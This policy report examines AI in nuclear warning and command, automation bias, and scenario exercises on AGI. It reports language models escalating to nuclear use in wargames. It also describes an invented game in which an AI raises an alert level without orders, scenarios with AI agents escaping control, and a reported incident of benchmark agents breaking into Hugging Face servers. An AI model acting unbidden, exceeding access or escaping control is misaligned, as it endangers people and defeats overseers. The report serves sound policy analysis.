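Baxter recommends four steps. Schools should teach a standard curriculum in AI literacy. Institutions should work out where AI adds value and where it should play no part. They should also decide which skills people can safely lose, but critical thinking should never be one of them. Policymakers should govern how AI develops and spreads. The curriculum would take many years to affect anyone in a command post. Deciding where AI should play no part could help much sooner, because a commander could, for example, require officers to write their own assessment before seeing the machine's. The essay's reasoning also implies a need for regular practice without AI, which Baxter does not list.

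Kevin Cutright, a retired Army officer who taught philosophy at West Point, works on the same problem at the Council. According to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's page *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, he holds that AI should "most often support, not supplant, human judgment". In earlier scholarship, he argued that empathy, properly understood, strengthens critical reasoning under pressure. This is relevant to nuclear crises, where an officer has to imagine why an adversary might be acting as it is. His principle about AI still needs a test for telling support from replacement, and a paper in which he sets one out is hard to find. A public record of the webinar on AI and cognition that the Lab planned for 2026 is also hard to find.

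### One alarm in a thousand

A human in the loop is a person who must make or approve a decision that a machine informs. That person protects against the machine's mistakes only by sometimes disagreeing with it for good reasons. Baxter's concern is therefore directly relevant to Stewart's.

An illustration with invented numbers makes the point. Suppose that an attack occurs in one warning period in a million. A warning system catches 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1 percent of quiet periods. The chance that an alarm is real is then:

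(0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.001

About one alarm in a thousand is real, even though the system seems extremely accurate, because attacks are so rare that even a few false alarms far outnumber them.

An officer who remembers this will treat an alarm as a reason to look for other evidence. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, instead leads the officer to take "99 percent" to mean that the alarm is almost certainly real. Suppose a careful officer rejects 99 of every 100 false alarms. Out of 1,000 false alarms, the officer passes 10 up the chain of command. If the same officer accepts half of all alarms unchecked and examines the rest as carefully as before, that number rises to 505. A person must approve the alarm in both cases, but this requirement now stops about half of the errors instead of nearly all of them.

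The answer also depends on what officials believed beforehand. If a crisis raises the chance of attack to one in a thousand per period, the same alarm has about an even chance of being real. A flawed intelligence summary that exaggerates the danger can therefore make a false alarm much more convincing, without any fault in the warning system. This is a simple case of the errors Shanahan describes, which cascade from one system to another.

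In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false, partly because he expected a real first strike to use many more missiles. That reasoning did not come from the system, and an officer trained only to check its output might not have thought of it.

### Do people check the machine?

Experiments on automation bias support the concern. In a simulated flight task that the psychologists Skitka, Mosier and Burdick ran in 1999, people with a reliable but imperfect aid did worse than people without one. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. The participants were students, so trained crews may do better.

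Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) reports that researchers at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, found that people followed an AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". The article also describes a Princeton study in which an agreeable chatbot made people more confident but no more accurate. That combination would be dangerous in a warning centre, because colleagues often take confidence as a sign that somebody has checked.

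People can also reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which researchers call algorithm aversion. An earlier experiment by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, found that people with the least experience of AI leaned slightly towards aversion. Those with a little knowledge were more prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. This supports Baxter's call for AI literacy, but it also suggests that a short course could teach people just enough to make them trust AI too much. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, have since studied the same question with cadets at West Point, a group much closer to the officials discussed here.

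A direct test of the Council's argument would put experienced officers through a simulated warning crisis containing a false alarm, some with AI advice and some without. After months of ordinary work with or without AI, they would all face another simulated crisis without it. The first crisis would measure automation bias and the second skill loss. Most existing studies do not separate the two effects.

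### Models as players

Other researchers have had language models play the leaders in simulated nuclear crises. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* describes a tournament of 21 games run by Kenneth Payne at King's College London, in which all three models tested escalated under pressure. They sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose accommodation or withdrawal, and tactical nuclear weapons appeared in about 95 percent of the games. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five older models run eight imaginary countries and also found escalation that was hard to predict.

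These games are weak evidence about what a model would do with real weapons, which no government proposes to give it. The models knew only the invented scenario, a different set of permitted moves might have changed their behaviour, and developers have since replaced those models. Human players also escalate in wargames, so the models' behaviour is best judged against theirs. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. They found broad agreement between people and models, but significant differences in the actions each chose.

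The results matter more for advice. An official who asks a model for options may receive a list that leans towards force, and this tendency is hard to see in any single answer. Automation bias would then make the official more likely to follow the model's advice. A command that wants to use such a model should test it on many versions of the same crisis and show users how often it recommends backing down.

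### The leader decides, on information from somewhere

Political leaders, not AI, decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and in the United States the president alone decides. This largely answers the fear of a machine that launches by itself, but it does little to address the worry that leaders could act on wrong information. A president with minutes to decide can't inspect the sensor data and has to trust what the system and its operators report.

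How poor it is depends on how much time leaders have. Shanahan notes that they may have only minutes if they plan to launch on warning, but days or weeks in other crises, when advisers can challenge a bad assessment. Kimball wants states to abandon plans for prompt retaliation. Abandoning them would make a false alarm less dangerous whether it came from AI, an older computer or a tired operator, and so may do more good than any rule about AI alone.

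Better information could also stabilize a crisis. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024), an earlier article for CNAS, Scharre and Depp argue that well-designed AI could improve early warning and make a country more confident that it could retaliate after an attack, which reduces the pressure to act first. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Lin complained that the debate was mostly negative and covered only a small part of what analysts should discuss. A year later, Lin joined Slovic in warning about overloaded leaders.

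The invented numbers partly support this view. If AI cut the false alarm rate a hundredfold, operators would face far fewer alarms, and about one in eleven would be real instead of one in a thousand. But most alarms would still be false, and the system's good record would make people more inclined to believe it. AI is most likely to help where it adds an independent source of evidence or gives leaders more time, and most likely to do harm where it replaces a source or makes leaders think they can decide faster.

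### What governments have promised

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in a non-binding statement the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for 2025 says that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use requires positive human action.

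Both texts deal with the end of the process, so an official could satisfy them while relying entirely on a machine's account of what was happening. The US had gone further in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, quoted in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, by promising to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision. "Informing" covers warning and analysis, where AI is arriving first. The State Department had similar language in a draft declaration on military AI during Stewart's time there, but Shanahan notes that the final version does not mention nuclear weapons. Within weeks of the Biden-Xi statement, Saltini and Pan (2024) argued in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that governments needed to do more than keep a person in the loop.

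Since then, governments have talked more about AI while nuclear diplomacy has deteriorated. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026, and in May a conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement. In September Donald Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that at the same summit Xi urged that AI stay under human control, while Trump resisted curbs. A channel could help the two governments resolve a false alarm, but it does not settle what human control requires.

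Congress has moved slowly too. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) was still urging legislators to put robust limits into the defence act for 2027. By November, Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) found that governments had still not formally committed to renouncing AI launch decisions. It nevertheless presents cooperation as fairly promising, because militaries absorb new technology slowly and an agreement reached now would not be out of date within months.

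Kimball wants nuclear states to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, to accept independent audits and to discuss automatic "firebreaks" that would block escalation by AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* proposes a common method for judging AI in American NC3 before the military adopts it. Both proposals could also cover the people who work with the AI. A government could report how long its warning officers have to decide, whether they can see evidence that has not passed through the AI, and how often they reject false alarms in exercises, without revealing how its sensors work.

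## Scenario exercises on AGI and the comparison with AI safety organisations

No government has yet faced a crisis caused by AGI, so the Lab uses invented scenarios to prepare officials for one. It does this through the AGI and National Security Convergence Project, a partnership with the Future of Life Institute. The two organisations want decision-makers to understand AGI well enough to protect national security from its dangers and still benefit from it. The Lab has experience training security leaders through exercises, and the institute has worked on educating policymakers about AGI.

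### The fellowship

The project's main known activity is a fellowship for professionals with roughly ten or more years of experience. The Council's call for applicants survives in MyCVCreator's repost, *AI & National Security Convergence Fellowship*. The Lab invited US citizens from diplomacy, defence, law, Congress and technical fields, and did not require them to know much about AI.

The Lab planned to begin with a scenario exercise in Washington on November 13, 2025, and to hold the first of six 90-minute sessions on November 17. The sessions would continue monthly until April 13, 2026, half of them online, with readings, guest experts and debates. A second scenario exercise would follow on May 7. In mid-July the fellows would spend a day on two matrix games about escalation, involving military use of AI and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

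The six sessions provide nine hours of teaching, enough to give an experienced official some good questions to ask but not enough to teach them to judge a developer's technical claims. The order of events is sensible because the fellows face a crisis scenario before the first class and another after the last. If the two scenarios were similar, the Lab could compare the fellows' decisions to see what the teaching changed. It does not appear to have published such a comparison, or any other results from the exercises and games.

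The project's budget is also unclear, since the call gives no sum. The Future of Life Institute (2025) has disclosed a $1.5 million grant to the Federation of American Scientists for its work on AI and global risk. The institute's *2025 Grants* page does not list the Council, but it includes only some of the year's awards. The institute may have paid for the fellowship or contributed only expertise.

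### A matrix game, move by move

A matrix game is a seminar wargame in which players argue for what their actions achieve and an umpire rules on the result. Matrix games need almost no written rules, so a designer can build one on any subject people can argue about. Domaingue describes the usual form in *Use Matrix Games in Training*. Six to eight people play in teams of two, each representing a country, an organisation or a person. A team announces one action, its intended effect and two or three reasons why it should work. The other teams explain why it might fail. The umpire then decides the result, or asks the group to estimate the odds and rolls dice. A successful action becomes part of the story, and the next team takes its turn. After two or three hours, the players step out of their roles and discuss what they learned.

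In an invented example, three teams play the United States, China and an American AI company whose system plans military operations better than any human staff. The Lab's own games may use different rules.

In the first move, the American team tries to connect the system to missile defences in the Pacific so that they will react faster. It argues that the Pentagon already has a contract, that the company's engineers are on site and that commanders fear a surprise attack. The Chinese team objects that old radars cannot supply the data the system needs. All six players write down the chance of success and reveal their numbers together: 30, 50, 60, 60, 70 and 80 percent. The median is 60, so the action succeeds on a roll of 60 or less out of 100. The umpire rolls 35, so the system is now connected, and every later argument has to start from that fact.

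In move 2, the Chinese team uses a crisis channel to ask Washington to disconnect the system within the hour. The Americans reply that no officer would switch off working defences in a crisis. The estimates are 20, 30, 40, 40, 50 and 90, with a median of 40. The umpire rolls 71, and the request fails. The player who wrote 90 explains that she thought the channel reached the officers running the system. Everyone else had assumed it ended at the State Department.

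In Move 3, the umpire announces that the system has raised the alert level without an order. The company's team tries to shut the system down remotely. The American team says only the military commander can do that, while the company's team says its contract lets it stop unsafe use. Neither team can point to a rule that settles the matter.

The umpire can choose a winner and continue the game, but the players have already learned two useful things that do not depend on the dice. The second move exposed an assumption that one player did not know she was making, and the third exposed a gap in authority that a lawyer could close before any such system exists.

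### What similar exercises have found

RAND's AGI exercises are the closest parallel with published results. They are guided discussions in which nobody rules on each move, so they probably resemble the Lab's scenario exercises more than its matrix games. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour scenario. Participants play senior members of the National Security Council after a cyberattack by an unknown party has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls.

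While the culprit was unknown, participants faced incompatible choices. If China was responsible, they wanted to respond forcefully to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait, but if AI agents had acted alone, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. A government that wrongly blamed China could therefore antagonise the partner it most needed. Participants also did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first, or whether the government could shut down only the riskiest machines. Officials can work on those questions now, and the answers would also help against ordinary hackers.

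According to the report, 33 of the 50 participants were analysts and 17 were current or former officials. The exercises are therefore better evidence of which questions would arise than of how a real cabinet would answer them.

RAND has also run ten exercises on AI and biology, with 119 participants. The scenario involved the accidental release of an AI-generated virus and a race to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as the most important need. Parthemore and Weber's strategy of denial relies on the same capability, but the ranking supports their strategy only modestly, because people who have just spent two hours imagining a pandemic will naturally want to detect the next one sooner.

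### Why a game cannot supply probabilities

The 60 percent in the invented game is the middle of six opinions, and six other people might have settled on 30. Dstl's *Beyond the Matrix* (2023), a presentation by the British defence ministry's research laboratory, lists several ways such judgements go wrong. Games drift towards the subjects players know best. Umpires bring their own biases, and asking the whole group for odds can reinforce groupthink. The most senior or expert person in the room can also dominate. That is a particular risk when a few AI specialists play alongside officials new to the subject.

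Rulings are also hard to repeat. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, had AI judges rule on 378 actions from nine runs of a similar game, keeping the die rolls fixed. When a judge set the odds freely and then ruled on the same actions again, 14 to 16 percent of outcomes changed. When it could only adjust a number from a rulebook, 3 to 6 percent changed. Human umpires may be more or less consistent than these models, but setting the odds freely is closer to how an ordinary matrix game works.

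Small inconsistencies add up over a game. If each ruling had a 15 percent chance of going the other way on a second attempt, independently of the rest, then over 12 rulings the chance of at least one change would be:

1 − 0.85¹² ≈ 0.86

Since every move builds on earlier ones, a single change near the start could lead to a different war, or to none.

Dstl responded by designing a matrix game called *Contested*, in which the designers set the chances of success in advance with experts' help. This makes rulings more consistent and lets anyone inspect the assumptions. The method would help less with superintelligence, because experts would have to guess the chances rather than draw on history, as they can for a naval blockade.

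For the same reason, a game cannot show how a real AI system would behave. In RAND's cyberattack scenario, the designers decided that the agents would escape control and spread around the world. Many participants concluded that an effective response might be nearly impossible, but that conclusion follows largely from how far the designers had let the agents spread. Using real models as players, as Kenneth Payne did for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), gives evidence about those models, but nobody can do this with a superintelligence that does not exist.

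Real incidents are better evidence of what AI systems do than scenario exercises are. The game Epstein used was about a July 2026 incident in which AI agents on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In an exercise built on such a case, players can start from known behaviour and discuss what officials would have done. The Lab could also run the same game with several groups and publish the arguments and rulings, so that outsiders could see which problems came up in every game and which depended on one umpire.

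### Four starting points

RAND's participants disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. The Council and organisations that work mainly on AI safety differ in a similar way, although the Future of Life Institute has taken up both approaches.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Convergence* sets out an idea close to the Council's converging risks. The institute argues that policymakers have studied technologies separately, while AI can amplify the dangers of many at once. It distinguishes convergence "by technology" from convergence "by security environment". Judging by its examples, the first means that AI combines with another technology, as when it helps to design a pathogen. The second means that AI changes the conditions in which states deter one another, as when AI surveillance makes nuclear forces easier to find. The Council's concept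 can link climate and nuclear weapons without involving AI, but in the institute's version AI is always part of the problem, which makes it the natural place to intervene.

The Future of Life Institute's current campaigns go further. Its list of projects includes a statement against unsafe superintelligence, an advertising campaign for regulation and a study in which Anthony Aguirre argues that superintelligent agents would take power from the people who build them.

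In *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy describes itself as a think tank concerned with everything from today's best models to superintelligence, and says it wants to protect innovation while managing large risks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, gives priority to the risk of losing control of AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues warn that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could cause human extinction. They propose an agreement between states that would halt dangerous advances while keeping current, safe uses of AI available.

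| Organisation | Main danger | What it studies | Main evidence | Audience | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converging Risks Lab | AI outpacing or weakening officials' judgement | Threat fields and the institutions that manage them | Expert discussion, exercises, other people's studies | Security officials | Training, AI literacy, rules that vary with risk |
| Future of Life Institute | Losing control of superintelligence | AI and its effect on each type of weapon | Policy analysis, position papers | The public and the US government | Regulation that keeps AI under human control |
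| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Several, with no clear first | AI models, from current ones to superintelligence | Policy research | Policymakers and industry leaders | Policy on subjects such as model evaluations and export controls |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Extinction caused by superintelligence | Advances in AI capability | Arguments about future systems | Governments | An international halt to dangerous advances |

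### Misuse and loss of control overlap

The Council and AI safety organisations are both concerned with the misuse of AI and with losing control of it. The Lab's project opens its call for fellows with the need to maintain oversight and control of AI, and its July games were to include superintelligence. Scher and colleagues list misuse among their reasons for a halt. Hamza Chaudhry, a Washington lead at the Future of Life Institute, works on AI's links to weapons of mass destruction and nuclear command. According to NoticeBard, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy included models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities among the subjects of its 2025 fellowship.

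Still, these organisations can mean different things by "control". Baxter's concern is that an official may lose control of a decision by trusting an obedient system too much. Scher and colleagues fear a system that pursues its own goals even when people are paying attention. Training helps a great deal with the first problem, but much less with a system that can outwit a well-trained official. So although the Lab uses the word "superintelligence", its remedies would not necessarily work against one.

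The organisations also share funders. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, lists six grants to the Council worth about $12.4 million, all under biosecurity. The largest, $6.53 million over three years, also covers general operations, so some of it could support work on AI, though there is no public sign that it has. Open Philanthropy also once gave the Future of Life Institute $100,000 for general support and helped fund the RAND centre that ran the AGI exercises. Shared funding helps explain why these organisations meet and take up similar subjects, but it does not show that a donor shaped their conclusions.

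Staff also move between the Council and AI safety organisations. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy lists Cutright and Michelle Parker, the Council's fellow in AI and national security, as 2026 senior fellows. Parker led the US Agency for International Development's digital strategy and now directs AI at NetHope, which serves humanitarian organisations.

AI safety organisations have meanwhile adopted the security world's methods. The UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, worked with RAND Europe on exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). The Future of Life Institute helped to survey national security practitioners about AI, and by October 2026 the results were ready for experts from government and industry to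 discuss (Verman and Karlen, 2026, *IST Convenes Industry, Government, and Researchers on AI and National Security*).

### What each approach offers and misses

In the invented game, an AI system raised the alert level without an order. The Lab would ask who had authority to stop it and whether they had practised doing so. The case for this approach is that a government has to respond to whatever goes wrong, including failures that no test predicted. Clear authority and hardened networks help whether the cause is a foreign state, a criminal or the AI itself. But the Lab can do little to make such a failure less likely, because that depends on how developers train and test their models. Its exercises could also leave officials thinking of superintelligence as a faster version of today's software, if nobody in the room can explain why it might differ.

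Organisations that study AI models would ask why the system acted as it did and whether an evaluation could have caught the problem. Their approach has an advantage over the Council's because one safeguard in a model can protect against several dangers at once, whereas the Council would need a separate defence for each. But these organisations can go wrong by treating AI as the decisive factor in every case. The Future of Life Institute cites research in which AI generated thousands of possible chemical weapons, but an attacker still has to make and deliver one. A model can also pass every test and then mislead an officer who has seven minutes to act and no other source of information.

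Scher and colleagues would say that nobody should have built such a capable system before developers knew how to control it. If people could not correct a superintelligence after a mistake, a response plan would be of little use, and even a modest chance of extinction would justify great sacrifices to prevent it. Their case depends on how likely such a system is to escape control, which no exercise can establish. The halt they propose would also require rival states to accept and verify limits on a technology they both want. Because it would leave current AI in use, it would not prevent the intelligence errors that worry Shanahan.
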